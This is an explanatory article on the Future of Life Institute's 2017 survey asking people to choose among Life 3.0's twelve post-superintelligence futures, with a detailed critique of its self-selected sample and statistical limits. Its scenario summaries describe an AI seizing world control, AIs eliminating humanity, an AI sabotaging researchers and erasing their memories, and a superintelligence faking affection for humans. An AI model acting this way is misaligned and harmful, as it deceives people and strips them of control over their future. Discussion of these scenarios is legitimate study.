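# Surveys That Ask People to Choose a Future After Superintelligence

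## What is a scenario-choice survey, and which twelve futures did Life 3.0 describe?

In a scenario-choice survey, researchers describe several possible long-run futures and ask each respondent which one they prefer. The best-known example covers futures in which superintelligent artificial intelligence (AI) arrives or is prevented. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, opened the survey in August 2017 to accompany *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and FLI's president. The survey's twelve futures come from the book's fifth chapter.

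*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), a results page reporting answers from 14,866 people, defines superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond human level. *Life 3.0* defines general intelligence as the ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent. A machine that performs every cognitive task about as well as a person would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence. Some of the twelve futures contain very capable robots but no superintelligence.

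Asking people which future they want is different from asking which future they expect. Tegmark has reported answers to both questions. He writes that about half the AI experts at a conference in Puerto Rico guessed that human-level AGI would exist by 2055, and that at a follow-up two years later the year had dropped to 2047. Time will show how good those forecasts were, but preferences can't be tested this way. People may also want the opposite of what they expect. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will wipe out humanity may, for that reason, prefer a world in which nobody builds it.

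How far anyone can generalise from the answers depends on how people came to take the survey. A self-selected sample consists of people who found a survey and decided to take it. In a probability sample, researchers draw respondents at random, so that everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Researchers select or weight a representative sample to match a population on stated characteristics, such as age or education, but it need not be a probability sample. FLI's sample was self-selected because its respondents were volunteers.

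### Why Tegmark wrote the scenarios

*Life 3.0* opens with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside a company who secretly build an AI called Prometheus and use it to take over the world. Tegmark (2017) ends the story by asking readers how they would write the ending of the real one. At the end of chapter four, he argues that "What will happen?" is a trick question and that it is better to ask what *should* happen. Asking what will happen would make sense if a far more advanced alien civilisation arrived tomorrow, because humans would have almost no influence over the answer, whereas an advanced AI civilisation would exist only because humans had built it. Tegmark adds that people who don't know what they want are unlikely to get it.

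The argument is sound, but it shows only that preferences can matter, not that they will decide the outcome. Tegmark gives a counterexample in chapter five, where he writes that no reasonable leader wants a nuclear war, yet one could still start by accident. Readers' wishes also do not directly determine what the people who build AI systems decide.

Tegmark means the scenarios to prompt reflection, and he poses seven questions before describing them: whether there should be superintelligence at all; whether humans should continue, change or give way to something else; whether humans or machines should be in control; whether AIs should be conscious; whether to maximise good experiences, minimise suffering or leave both alone; whether life should spread into the cosmos; and whether a civilisation needs a purpose that its human ancestors would sympathise with. He recommends writing down tentative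 answers, reading the chapter, and then checking whether they have changed. He chose the twelve futures to span the range of hopes and fears he had found in the literature, but he doesn't claim they are exhaustive and admits that many lack detail. At the end of chapter four he wonders how readers would rank them from best to worst, while at the end of chapter five he asks instead whether readers have a clear favourite.

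### The twelve scenarios

Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, gave survey takers a "cheatsheet" that describes each future in a sentence or two, in the same words as a table in the book. Its term "cyborgs" means humans with technologically enhanced bodies, and "uploads" means human minds that run as software. The first two columns below condense Conn's descriptions, and the rest combines them with Tegmark's longer accounts.

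| Scenario | What happens | Does superintelligence exist? | Who holds power? | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist peacefully thanks to property rights | Yes, many | Property owners, in practice the AIs | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Yes, one | The AI | Yes |
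| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist peacefully without property and with a guaranteed income | No | Humans | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only as far as necessary to stop anyone building another superintelligence | Yes, one | Humans, except on that single matter | Yes |
| Protector god | A hidden AI raises human happiness while people still feel in control | Yes, one | The AI | Yes |
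| Enslaved god | Humans confine an AI and use it to produce technology and wealth, for good or ill | Yes, confined | The AI's human controllers | Yes |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humanity | Yes | The AI or AIs | No |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy heirs | Yes | The AIs | No |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Yes, one | The AI | Some |
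| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans certain AI research for good | No | A bureaucracy run by humans | Yes |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish | No, once the change is complete | Humans, with no named ruler | Yes, in far smaller numbers |
| Self-destruction | Humanity drives itself extinct by other means before building superintelligence | No | Nobody | No |

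Tegmark closes the chapter by sorting the futures into three groups. Humans coexist with superintelligence in the libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, protector god, enslaved god and zookeeper scenarios. Something prevents superintelligence in the gatekeeper, 1984, reversion and egalitarian utopia scenarios. Humanity dies out in the other three, replaced by AIs in the conquerors and descendants scenarios and by nothing in self-destruction.

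### Living alongside superintelligence

The summary of the libertarian utopia uses the word "peacefully" but omits much of Tegmark's fuller version, in which the Earth has machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. Competing superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, nobody else can challenge them, and the only rule is the protection of private property. Many humans in the mixed zones have sold a little land to the AIs for a permanent income. Because the rules protect only property, a vindictive person could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy in a virtual world. Tegmark also doubts that the arrangement would last, since the AIs need nothing from humans and so have no obvious reason to keep respecting human property for millennia.

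The benevolent dictator prevents that kind of suffering by taking away the freedom that allows it. The AI works from a subtle model of human flourishing and divides the planet into sectors devoted to knowledge, art, religion, games and so on. People can move between sectors, and poverty and disease are gone. Everyone also wears a bracelet that lets the AI watch, punish, sedate or execute them. The summary omits the bracelet and mentions only "strict rules". Many inhabitants find their lives pleasant but pointless, because the AI has already discovered whatever they might have tried to find out.

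A protector god would let people feel that their achievements are their own. It might have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, or prevented an accidental nuclear war in a way that people attributed to luck. But it must let some preventable suffering happen, or its existence would become obvious, and it must withhold most of the technology it has invented.

Tegmark uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs to compare these two with the zookeeper. The protector god gives priority to meaning and purpose, the benevolent dictator to education and fun, and the zookeeper to food, safety and just enough stimulation to keep its humans interesting to watch. Given these priorities, it is odd that the end of the chapter lists the zookeeper as a "friendly AI". The label seems to come from a second version of the story, in which designers instruct an AI to keep at least a billion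 humans safe and happy, and it shuts them in a factory with drugs and virtual reality.

Only the enslaved god scenario leaves humans in control of a superintelligence. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for this by default when they work on controlling or confining AI. The outcome depends on the controllers, who could end disease and poverty or set up a brutally repressive regime, and whose successors might have worse goals. If the AI is conscious, its confinement may amount to solitary imprisonment. One remedy is to build only AIs that have no experiences, but Tegmark calls this a risky gamble because if such a system escaped and eliminated humanity, nobody would be left in the universe to experience anything.

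### Keeping superintelligence from being built

Four of the twelve options contain no superintelligence: egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion and self-destruction. Egalitarian utopia is the easiest to misread, because Conn lists its inhabitants as humans, cyborgs and uploads without stating that superintelligence is absent. The cover text of the German edition, Tegmark's *Leben 3.0* (2017), describes it more plainly as a world with neither superintelligence nor property. A respondent who chose this future while picturing a wise AI sharing out the wealth would have misunderstood Tegmark's scenario.

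Tegmark took the egalitarian utopia from *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain. Robots build whatever people ask for from free designs, recycle the materials afterwards, and run on energy that costs almost nothing. A monthly income from the government stops anyone from hoarding. In the chapter's closing list, Tegmark says that nobody in this world builds a superintelligence because they lack incentives, but in his discussion of the scenario he says that the novel doesn't explain why. He expects continuing technological progress to produce one eventually, so by his own account this future may not be stable.

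Tegmark's proposed fix is the gatekeeper, an idea he credits to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. People would build one superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent another. It would begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If researchers persisted, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it. It would ignore everything else, including great suffering or human extinction. This future therefore belongs with prevention even though it contains a superintelligence, and anyone counting votes for and against superintelligence has to decide where to put it.

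The other two routes are much harsher. Tegmark believes that a global totalitarian state is the only workable way to make humanity give up a technology broadly. If some countries renounce a transformative technology and others don't, he argues, those that keep it will gain the wealth and power to take over. He cites Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War, when China had invented gunpowder but had developed firearms less aggressively. Readers may well dispute this argument, since it assumes that no agreement short of total surveillance could hold, but it explains why none of the twelve futures is a democracy that forbids superintelligence by ordinary law or treaty.

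Reversion is more violent in the book than the summary's mention of the Amish suggests. The Omegas release an engineered pandemic that cuts the world's population to about 100 million, roughly one in seventy-five of the people alive in 2017, and target it so that nobody with scientific or technical knowledge survives. Robots controlled by Prometheus, a superintelligence, then raze the cities and remove every trace of modern technology, before a thermonuclear explosion destroys Prometheus and the last of the robots. Tegmark estimates that this would hold off superintelligence for a little over a thousand years, during which humanity would have no defence against an asteroid.

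### Extinction and replacement

The conquerors might kill humans because they see them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. An AI could also do so without any hostility, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, where an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips kills everyone to use their atoms. In the descendants scenario, every human receives a lovable robotic child, humanity gradually dies out under a worldwide one-child policy, and the last generation feels like the luckiest ever to have lived. Tegmark doubts that the two futures differ as much as they seem to. Over billions of years, the only certain difference is how the last humans were treated and what they believed would come next, and a superintelligence with almost any goal could fake affection until they were gone.

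Self-destruction is on the list because living without advanced technology also carries risks, and because humans already have the means to harm themselves enormously. The chapter's subtitle is "The Next 10,000 Years", and small risks add up over that much time. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is one in a thousand each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in 10,000 years is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. Tegmark thinks the annual risk is probably higher at present, though he accepts that most scientists would expect some people to survive.

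While writing Life 3.0, Max Tegmark tried the scenarios out on friends and colleagues and found no consensus. Even people who liked one scenario tended to find something in it that bothered them.

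## What did the Future of Life Institute's survey ask, and what did people answer?

In August 2017 FLI asked visitors to its website to make the choice that had divided Tegmark's friends. The results page is dated 15 August, eight days before the American edition of *Life 3.0* went on sale. On that page, Tegmark writes that the book surveys experts' forecasts and that it is time to expand the conversation, because a future that benefits as many people as possible needs as many voices as possible. FLI had held a much narrower discussion in January, at a conference in Asilomar, California. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), the 146 attendees, who included AI researchers, economists and industry leaders, discussed and edited a list of 23 principles for AI. The principles mention superintelligence, which was the subject of the public survey.

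Tegmark published the share of respondents who chose each answer only as charts, and the text around them contains just the questions and the total of 14,866 respondents. A later essay reports that about a third of respondents ranked "minimizing suffering" highest among the aims of a future civilisation. The text of the results page, FLI's newsletter and its annual report don't give shares or a ranking for the twelve scenarios, or name the most popular one, so the winner remains unconfirmed.

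### A running total that stopped

The answers come from a period that began in August 2017 and ended at an unknown date. Tegmark promised that FLI would update the results regularly. FLI must have changed the page at least once, since it links to Conn's cheatsheet, which came out thirteen days after the page's date, but it is unclear when FLI last changed it. Kumar (2017), in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*, listed the page among the month's most popular articles on 3 September and invited readers to take the survey, but gave no total. An essay written in 2022 or later cites the figure of 14,866, and Tegmark's page still showed that figure, next to the promise of updates, at the end of September 2026.

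The survey reports a running total, so the percentages change as people answer. Two writers could correctly quote different percentages for the same scenario, so a percentage means little without the number of respondents on that day. In *Find out where you Stand on Artificial Intelligence*, Diana invited his blog's readers to look at the results but recorded neither a percentage nor a total. With those figures, it might be possible to tell whether early and later respondents wanted the same things.

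In its annual report, the Future of Life Institute gives a larger number, claiming that the survey "drew over 50,000 people" in 2017. This probably means visitors to the page, because the claim comes in a passage about web traffic, beside a count of people who read FLI's most popular article (over 47,000) and a remark that its nuclear apps drew people "by the tens of thousands". If so, most people who looked at the survey did not take it, or at least do not appear in the results, which include 14,866 people, less than 30% of 50,000.

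It is also possible that 50,000 people answered and that FLI never added most of their answers to the charts. Tegmark's phrase "the first 14,866 people" doesn't rule out later respondents. The first reading fits the wording of the report better, but neither FLI document is conclusive. Either way, 14,866 is the only total that FLI gave for the answers it published.

The total of 14,866 also applies to the survey as a whole, and the text gives no separate count for each question. The scenario question comes last on the results page. If it also came last in the questionnaire and people could stop early, fewer than 14,866 may have chosen a scenario, because online respondents often skip questions or quit early.

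### What respondents saw before they chose

What each scenario's share means depends on whether people could pick one scenario or several. Tegmark introduces the scenario chart as a breakdown of "the options people prefer", which fits either format. If each person had one choice, the twelve shares should add up to 100%, apart from rounding. If people could tick several and FLI divided each scenario's ticks by the number of respondents, the shares could add up to far more. Anyone with a picture of the chart could add up the bars, but a sum of 100% wouldn't prove that each person had one choice, because FLI might have divided by the total number of ticks instead. In that case, a person who ticked four scenarios would have counted four times as much as a person who ticked one.

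The order of the options matters too. People who read a list on a screen often favour the entries near the top, so survey designers shuffle the list for each respondent to reduce the effect. FLI's written accounts don't mention shuffling. Conn's cheatsheet lists libertarian utopia first and self-destruction last, and all three scenarios in which humanity dies out are in the bottom half of the list of twelve. If the questionnaire used the same fixed order, the effects of position and appeal would be hard to separate, because the futures that most people would find least bearable also came low on the list. Among the attractive options at the top, a lead of a few points might reflect only position.

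How much respondents knew about each scenario is also uncertain. They may have seen only the names, or the names with short descriptions, and some had read the book's whole chapter on the scenarios. The results page refers readers to Conn's cheatsheet for short descriptions and to that chapter, chapter five, for the advantages and drawbacks. Conn published the cheatsheet on 28 August, when the book had been on sale in the United States for only five days. Unless the questionnaire contained its own descriptions, people who answered in the first week knew little more than labels such as "Protector God" and "1984". Later respondents could have read the summaries, but nothing indicates how many did.

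FLI offered the results page in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Russian as well as English, but the cheatsheet only in English and French. FLI credits volunteers with much of its Japanese and Russian outreach, including translation. It is unclear whether FLI also translated the questionnaire, or whether the 14,866 includes answers in every language. Small differences in wording could also affect people's answers. For example, Tegmark's German cover describes the egalitarian utopia more plainly than Conn's summary does.

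A more serious problem is that respondents could see the results before answering. Tegmark's page invites readers to take the survey in two places, just above the charts and below them. Kumar's newsletter said the page featured other people's answers, then asked readers to add their own. A visitor who scrolled down knew which scenario was ahead before choosing one. Some people join the winning side and others react against it, so the direction of the effect is hard to guess. But the answers were not independent, and an early lead could have influenced thousands of later choices. Pollsters normally hide interim results from people who have yet to answer. Showing them made sense for FLI because it wanted a public conversation.

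### The questions in order

The survey overlaps only partly with the seven questions Tegmark asks at the start of chapter five. The table follows the order of the results page.

| Subject | What FLI asked | Closest question in *Life 3.0* |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and value | When, if ever, AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether this will be good | None of the seven |
| Superintelligence | Whether respondents want general intelligence far beyond human level | Whether there should be superintelligence |
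| Control | Who should be in control if superintelligence arrives | Whether humans or machines should be in control |
| Consciousness | Whether a respondent's own AI helper should have subjective experience | Whether AIs should be conscious |
| Goals | What a future civilisation should strive for | Whether to maximise good experiences, minimise suffering or leave both alone |
| Space | Whether life should spread into the cosmos | The same |
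| Scenarios | Which of the twelve futures respondents prefer | Whether readers have a clear favourite, asked at the end of the chapter |

The survey doesn't include the book's question about whether humans should continue, change or give way to something else. Tegmark does ask what sort of future people want, under the general heading "What Should the Future Look Like?", but this seems to introduce the questions that follow. As far as the page shows, respondents could express a view on human survival only through their choice of scenario.

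The opening question combines a forecast with a judgement. Tegmark presents it as a controversy that divides even leading AI researchers, under the heading "How soon, and should we welcome or fear it?" Even people who expect machines never to outperform humans at every intellectual task can say whether it would be good if they did, but they are judging a hypothetical, while people who expect it in ten years are judging the world their children will live in. On timing, Tegmark wrote in his message for the annual report that most AI researchers expected AI to outperform humans on all cognitive tasks within decades.

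The level of ability also changes between the first question and the next. Outperforming humans at all intellectual tasks could mean being only slightly better than people at each of them, which falls well short of superintelligence. A respondent could therefore welcome machines that are a little better than the best human scientists but reject machines that no human could understand or control, without being inconsistent.

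Tegmark introduces the question about superintelligence with an argument on each side. He writes in his own voice that everything people love about civilisation is arguably a product of intelligence, so adding machine intelligence might achieve even more. He attributes the opposing argument to other people, who worry that the machines would control us and that their goals might not match ours. If the questionnaire used the same introduction, this difference may have encouraged a few more people to say yes. The question also sets no date or conditions, so "yes" could mean that a respondent wants superintelligence as soon as possible, or only after a century of safety research.

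The control question begins with "if superintelligence arrives", so people who don't want superintelligence can still answer it. This is useful because opponents may have strong views on how superintelligence should be handled. But choosing an answer doesn't imply support for superintelligence. Even if a large share of respondents favoured human control, most of them might prefer that superintelligence never arrive.

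FLI narrowed the book's question about consciousness from AIs in general to an AI helper that each respondent imagines getting one day. Tegmark contrasts a conscious helper with a "zombie", a philosophers' term for a being that acts conscious but experiences nothing, and adds that a zombie can "at best pretend". That phrase makes the unconscious helper sound like a fraud. People may also want different things from a household assistant than from a superintelligence that runs the world. Some might like a helper with feelings for company, while others might find it wrong to own one. Both attitudes are specific to helpers, so the answers wouldn't show whether respondents want the protector god or the benevolent dictator to have experiences.

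The answer to the question about space depends on what counts as life. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* uses the word broadly, to cover simple biological life (Life 1.0), life that can redesign its own "software" by learning, as humans do (Life 2.0), and life that could also redesign its "hardware", as an advanced AI might (Life 3.0). A reader of the book could count machines spreading through the galaxy as life. Someone who hadn't read it would probably picture people, plants and animals, and might answer the opposite way if asked about machines.

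The scenario question comes last, under the heading "The Ideal Society?" A respondent who takes the heading literally would choose the best imaginable world even if it could never last, while another might choose the best world that seems achievable. Tegmark doubts that the libertarian and egalitarian utopias would be stable, so the same person could choose different scenarios depending on how they read the heading.

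### The one confirmed answer

The figure for the goals question comes from the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, an essay on population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of happy and unhappy people. It cites FLI's survey of 14,866 people, in which "minimizing suffering" was the most popular aim for a future civilisation and roughly a third of respondents, about 5,000 people, ranked it highest.

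The Center for Reducing Suffering has an interest in this answer. Its *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes replies to critics of suffering-focused views, which give priority to reducing suffering. The essay gives both a source and a sample size for the number, so the Center's interest is no reason to distrust it. That interest may explain, though, why this result was discussed in prose and the scenario shares were not.

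Whether a third of the answers shows a strong preference depends on how many aims the survey listed. If it offered only the book's three options and each person picked one, an equal split would give each option a third, so roughly a third for the most popular would mean that respondents divided almost equally. With eight aims, an equal split would give each one 12.5%, and a third would be well above that. The Center's essay doesn't list the other aims, so the most popular one could have been strongly preferred or nearly tied with others.

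The phrase "ranked highest" is also the only hint in the written record about the response format. It could mean that people put the aims in order and a third put minimising suffering first. It could equally be a loose way of saying that a third ticked that option. Even if respondents ranked the aims, they may not have ranked the twelve scenarios, which is a much harder task.

The Center cites the result as evidence that the general population treats preventing future suffering, and worst-case outcomes in particular, as a key priority. The survey is too weak to support that claim. Its respondents were volunteers, and some who wanted to minimise suffering may have been thinking of chronic pain or factory farming rather than worst cases. A respondent could also rank this aim first while believing that happiness matters just as much, perhaps because suffering seems easier to reduce than happiness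 is to create.

Other studies described in the same essay measured the trade-off more directly. In a 2022 study in *Cognition*, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans to compare pairs of imaginary civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. The pairs were 1,000 people against 10,000, one million against ten million, and one billion against ten billion. When everyone was happy, participants generally preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but the preference for the larger civilisation weakened as the numbers grew, and on average they preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people.

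The researchers told participants that neither overpopulation nor a shortage of resources would be a problem. The Center for Reducing Suffering concedes that some may have worried about overpopulation anyway, which would help explain why they opposed ten billion happy people. In a pilot study with 172 participants, the same team asked what ratio of happy to unhappy people would justify creating a new world, and the average answer was around 100 to 1. In a 2015 survey of 99 people, Brian Tomasik asked whether they would accept one minute of extreme suffering in exchange for extra happy years of life. About 45% replied that no number of years would be enough.

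Two of these samples are small, and none of the studies asked about AI. But they make FLI's result easier to believe, because people who answered quite different questions also gave suffering extra weight. The studies are also relevant to the question about space. People who see little value in going from one billion happy people to ten billion may not care much whether life fills the galaxy, and they have a reason to oppose it if they fear that some of those lives would be miserable. FLI asked respondents about both subjects, so it could check whether people who put suffering first were less keen on spreading life. The essay gives only the overall share for the goals question and no results on space.

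### Checking the answers against each other

The most obvious check is to compare support for superintelligence with support for the four scenarios that exclude it, or five if the gatekeeper is included. If most respondents wanted superintelligence but a scenario without it came first, either their answers really conflicted or many of them misunderstood an option. Nobody can tell whether this happened without both sets of percentages.

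Even the complete charts would only give limits on how many people both wanted superintelligence and chose a scenario without it, because they count the replies to each question separately. Suppose that each person could choose only one scenario. If *y* is the share who wanted superintelligence and *e* is the share who chose a scenario without it, then the share who did both is at least *y* + *e* − 100%, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *y* and *e*. To take invented numbers, if 60% wanted superintelligence and 50% chose a scenario without it, then between 10% and 50% did both. If 60% wanted it and 30% chose a scenario without it, then between 0% and 30% did both. So the charts could prove that some people gave conflicting answers only if the two shares added up to more than 100%.

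The calculation is even harder if people could tick several scenarios. Someone who ticked both 1984 and reversion would appear in two bars, so adding the bars would overstate how many people chose a world without superintelligence. Someone could also reasonably have ticked both the protector god, which has superintelligence, and the egalitarian utopia, which doesn't, and so be counted as supporting both kinds of world.

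Some of the overlap would also reflect the wording rather than the respondents' values, because the egalitarian utopia is easy to misread. Few people could make the same mistake with 1984 or reversion, because in both summaries progress towards superintelligence explicitly stops. A researcher with records of individual answers could check whether supporters of superintelligence often chose the egalitarian utopia but hardly ever chose the other two. If so, misunderstanding would be a likely explanation, although they might also have chosen the egalitarian utopia because it is a far more pleasant place to live.

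A similar check is possible for control. Only the enslaved god scenario had humans controlling a superintelligence. If many respondents who wanted human control chose the protector god instead, they may have cared more about feeling in control than about being in control. If they chose the enslaved god and also wanted AI to be conscious, they would have approved of confining a conscious being, though they may have been thinking only of a household helper when they answered the consciousness question.

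The confirmed answer about suffering does not show which scenario people liked best either. Someone who cared only about suffering would have good reason to choose the benevolent dictator, but the third of respondents who ranked this aim highest presumably cared about other things too, perhaps including freedom.

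## Who took the survey, and can 14,866 volunteers speak for anyone else?

The 14,866 volunteers chose to follow an open link, and the people most likely to see it already had some interest in Tegmark, his book or the risks of AI.

### How people found the survey

The most obvious audience for the survey was the book's readers. Kumar also passed the invitation on to subscribers to FLI's newsletter, whom FLI describes on its sign-up form as people "who believe in our mission", and listed the month's publicity for the book. Tegmark had discussed it on Sam Harris's podcast and on the radio programmes *Science Friday* and *Think*, and had made an animated short with the video channel MinutePhysics. *Nature* and *Science* had reviewed it. Kumar doesn't record whether any of this sent people to the survey, but anyone who looked up the book afterwards could easily have found the survey. These audiences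 mostly spoke English and liked popular science.

Other websites brought in a few more. Diana, a futurist, sent his readers to the survey in June 2018, ten months after it opened. His post repeated FLI's argument that planning ahead is better than learning from mistakes when a technology is very powerful. A project blog at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore mentioned the survey after saying that Stephen Hawking and the novelist Vernor Vinge had alluded to the end of human civilisation. Visitors from either site had just read a reason to worry about AI. Nobody published how many respondents came by each route.

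How people reached the survey also affected what they knew about the scenarios. In an FLI podcast about the book, written up by Davey (2017) in *Transcript*, Conn told Tegmark that the ideal version of each scenario had sounded nice, but that it was hard to stay as optimistic once she had read about the pitfalls. People who came from the book had probably read about those pitfalls too, while many who came from the newsletter had not. If the two groups chose different scenarios, it could be because they were different sorts of people or because they had read different things.

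In his *Wall Street Journal* review, *When Machines Run Amok*, Frank Rose (2017) called Tegmark's wish that people should decide what they want "quite noble, if a tad naive", then complained that the website for the debate was full of promotional material for the book. Rose doesn't name the website, but he may have meant ageofai.org, where Kumar told subscribers they could join the discussion. The complaint also fits the results page, where Tegmark tells visitors just below the scenario chart that they can learn a lot more when they order the book.

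Rose objected that self-promotion doesn't help anyone understand what humanity faces. It also makes the sample less representative, because a page that doubles as an advertisement appeals mainly to people who might buy the book. That doesn't show which way the answers leaned. Tegmark's readers presumably included people excited about superintelligence and people frightened of it, and the bias could have favoured one scenario while hurting another.

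### What FLI disclosed about the respondents

Very little is known about who took the survey. In the text of the results page, Tegmark gives no ages, sexes, countries, education levels or occupations. He doesn't mention weights, which would correct for groups that were too large or too small, or any check against one person answering several times. Kumar's newsletter doesn't either. FLI may have collected some of this information or blocked repeat answers without describing it, but readers can't assume that it did.

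Repeat answers could matter because the scenario question divided people among twelve options. If 500 of the 14,866 answers were repeats, all for a scenario that would otherwise have had 10%, they would add about three points to its share, which could be enough to change the order of the leading scenarios. An enthusiastic online forum could have a similar effect without cheating if several hundred members followed the same link.

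FLI also never said which population the respondents were meant to represent. It translated the results page, which suggests that it wanted an international audience, but people who didn't use the internet, didn't read any of the page's languages or had never heard of the survey had no chance of taking part.

### Why more volunteers would not have helped

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) compares random sampling to tasting soup. If the soup is well stirred, one spoonful is enough to judge it, however big the pot is. A volunteer sample is like a spoonful of unstirred soup, and recruiting more volunteers in the same way mostly adds more of the same kinds of people.

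Meng, a statistician at Harvard University, gives an exact formula for the error. Give each member of a population the value 1 if they hold a certain view and 0 if they don't, so that the average is the share who hold it. Then

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The error is the share of respondents who hold the view minus the share of the whole population who hold it, and *f* is the fraction of the population that responded. The standard deviation *σ* measures how divided the population is, and is highest, at 0.5, when opinion splits evenly. The correlation *ρ* between responding and holding the view is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to respond, and positive if supporters are more likely to.

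To derive the formula, let *R* be 1 for people who respond and 0 for everyone else, and let *G* be 1 for people who hold the view and 0 for everyone else. The average of *R* is *f*, so the share of respondents who hold the view is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. That covariance equals *ρ* times the standard deviations of *G* and *R*, which are *σ* and √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing by *f* gives the formula. The derivation uses only algebra, so the formula holds for any sample, random or not, if people report their views truthfully.

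Suppose someone used FLI's survey to estimate what share of 250 million adults, roughly the adult population of the United States, want superintelligence, and the true share is half. Then *f* is about 0.006%, the square root is about 129.7 and *σ* is 0.5. A random sample of 14,866 would have a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.5/√14,866, or about 0.8 percentage points. For volunteers the error depends on *ρ*, which nobody has measured for this survey, so the correlations in the table are assumptions.

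| Assumed correlation | How much likelier supporters are to respond | Support among respondents | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 1.3 times | 56.5% | 6.5 points | About 59 |
| 0.005 | About 4.7 times | 82.4% | 32.4 points | About 2.4 |
| 0.0077, the highest possible here | Only supporters respond | 100% | 50 points | 1 |

The last column gives the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected error. The volunteer sample has a mean squared error of *ρ*² × ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*², and a small random sample of *m* people has one of about *σ*²/*m*. Setting these equal gives *m* = *f*/((1 − *f*)*ρ*²). With a correlation of 0.001, the 14,866 volunteers would be about as informative as 59 people chosen at random.

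A correlation of 0.001 is about 16 times as large as the correlation a random sample from this population would typically have by chance. It would mean that about 67 per million supporters responded, compared with 52 per million other people. A gap that size is easy to imagine between people who find superintelligence attractive and people who rarely think about it. For a correlation of 0.005, supporters would have to be nearly five times as likely to respond as others, which is a much stronger assumption.

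The square root shrinks as *f* grows, so more volunteers would reduce the error only if *ρ* didn't grow at the same time. Suppose four times as many people had answered and supporters were still 1.3 times as likely to respond. The square root would halve, but the correlation would double to 0.002, and support among respondents would still be 56.5%. A margin of error that ignored this bias would fall from 0.8 points to 0.4, so the wrong answer would look more precise. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". For the same reason, the survey wouldn't be much more trustworthy if the 50,000 people in FLI's annual report turned out to be respondents and not just visitors.

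Size does help when a dataset covers most of the population. At 80% coverage, the square root is only 0.5. No open web survey about superintelligence has close to that coverage.

Calculating *ρ* requires the true share from another source, because the survey only has answers from people who responded. Meng used the result of the 2016 US presidential election to check a large online survey, and found a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters, who were slightly less likely to report their choice. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

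Applying Meng's figure to FLI's survey would be a mistake. When 1% of people respond and opinion splits evenly, a correlation of 0.005 between opinion and responding gives an error of about 2.5 points. When 0.006% respond, the same correlation gives an error of about 32 points, because such a small sample can reach it only if supporters and opponents respond at very different rates. FLI also has no election result to check its survey against, since there has been no election on superintelligence.

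### Three vaccine surveys with a known answer

Researchers can't often check survey answers against official records, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) took three online surveys that tracked how many American adults had received a first dose and compared their estimates with counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

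| Survey | How the organisers found respondents | Typical number of answers | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Random selection of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to randomly selected households | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A panel recruited by post from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

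The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals included the CDC figure in ten of eleven waves, while Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and missed the CDC figure. Bradley and colleagues calculate that Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size in April 2021 was less than ten. Both large surveys also showed vaccination rising faster than it did.

The CDC's figures may have been slightly off, because states reported some doses late. Even allowing for a 5% error in those figures, Bradley and colleagues put the Delphi–Facebook error between 14 and 20 points and the Household Pulse error between 11 and 17.

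Similar problems appeared in other countries. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India, one with a median of 25,000 respondents and one with 2,700. The larger survey's error averaged 37%, compared with 14% for the smaller one. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys. Estimates from 29 of them differed significantly from the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points.

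Small surveys can be inaccurate too, as the German results show. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure. Axios–Ipsos was more accurate because of the effort put into recruitment. Ipsos, the polling company, even gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither at home. These members made up only about 1% of the sample, but leaving them out of one wave raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point, further from the truth.

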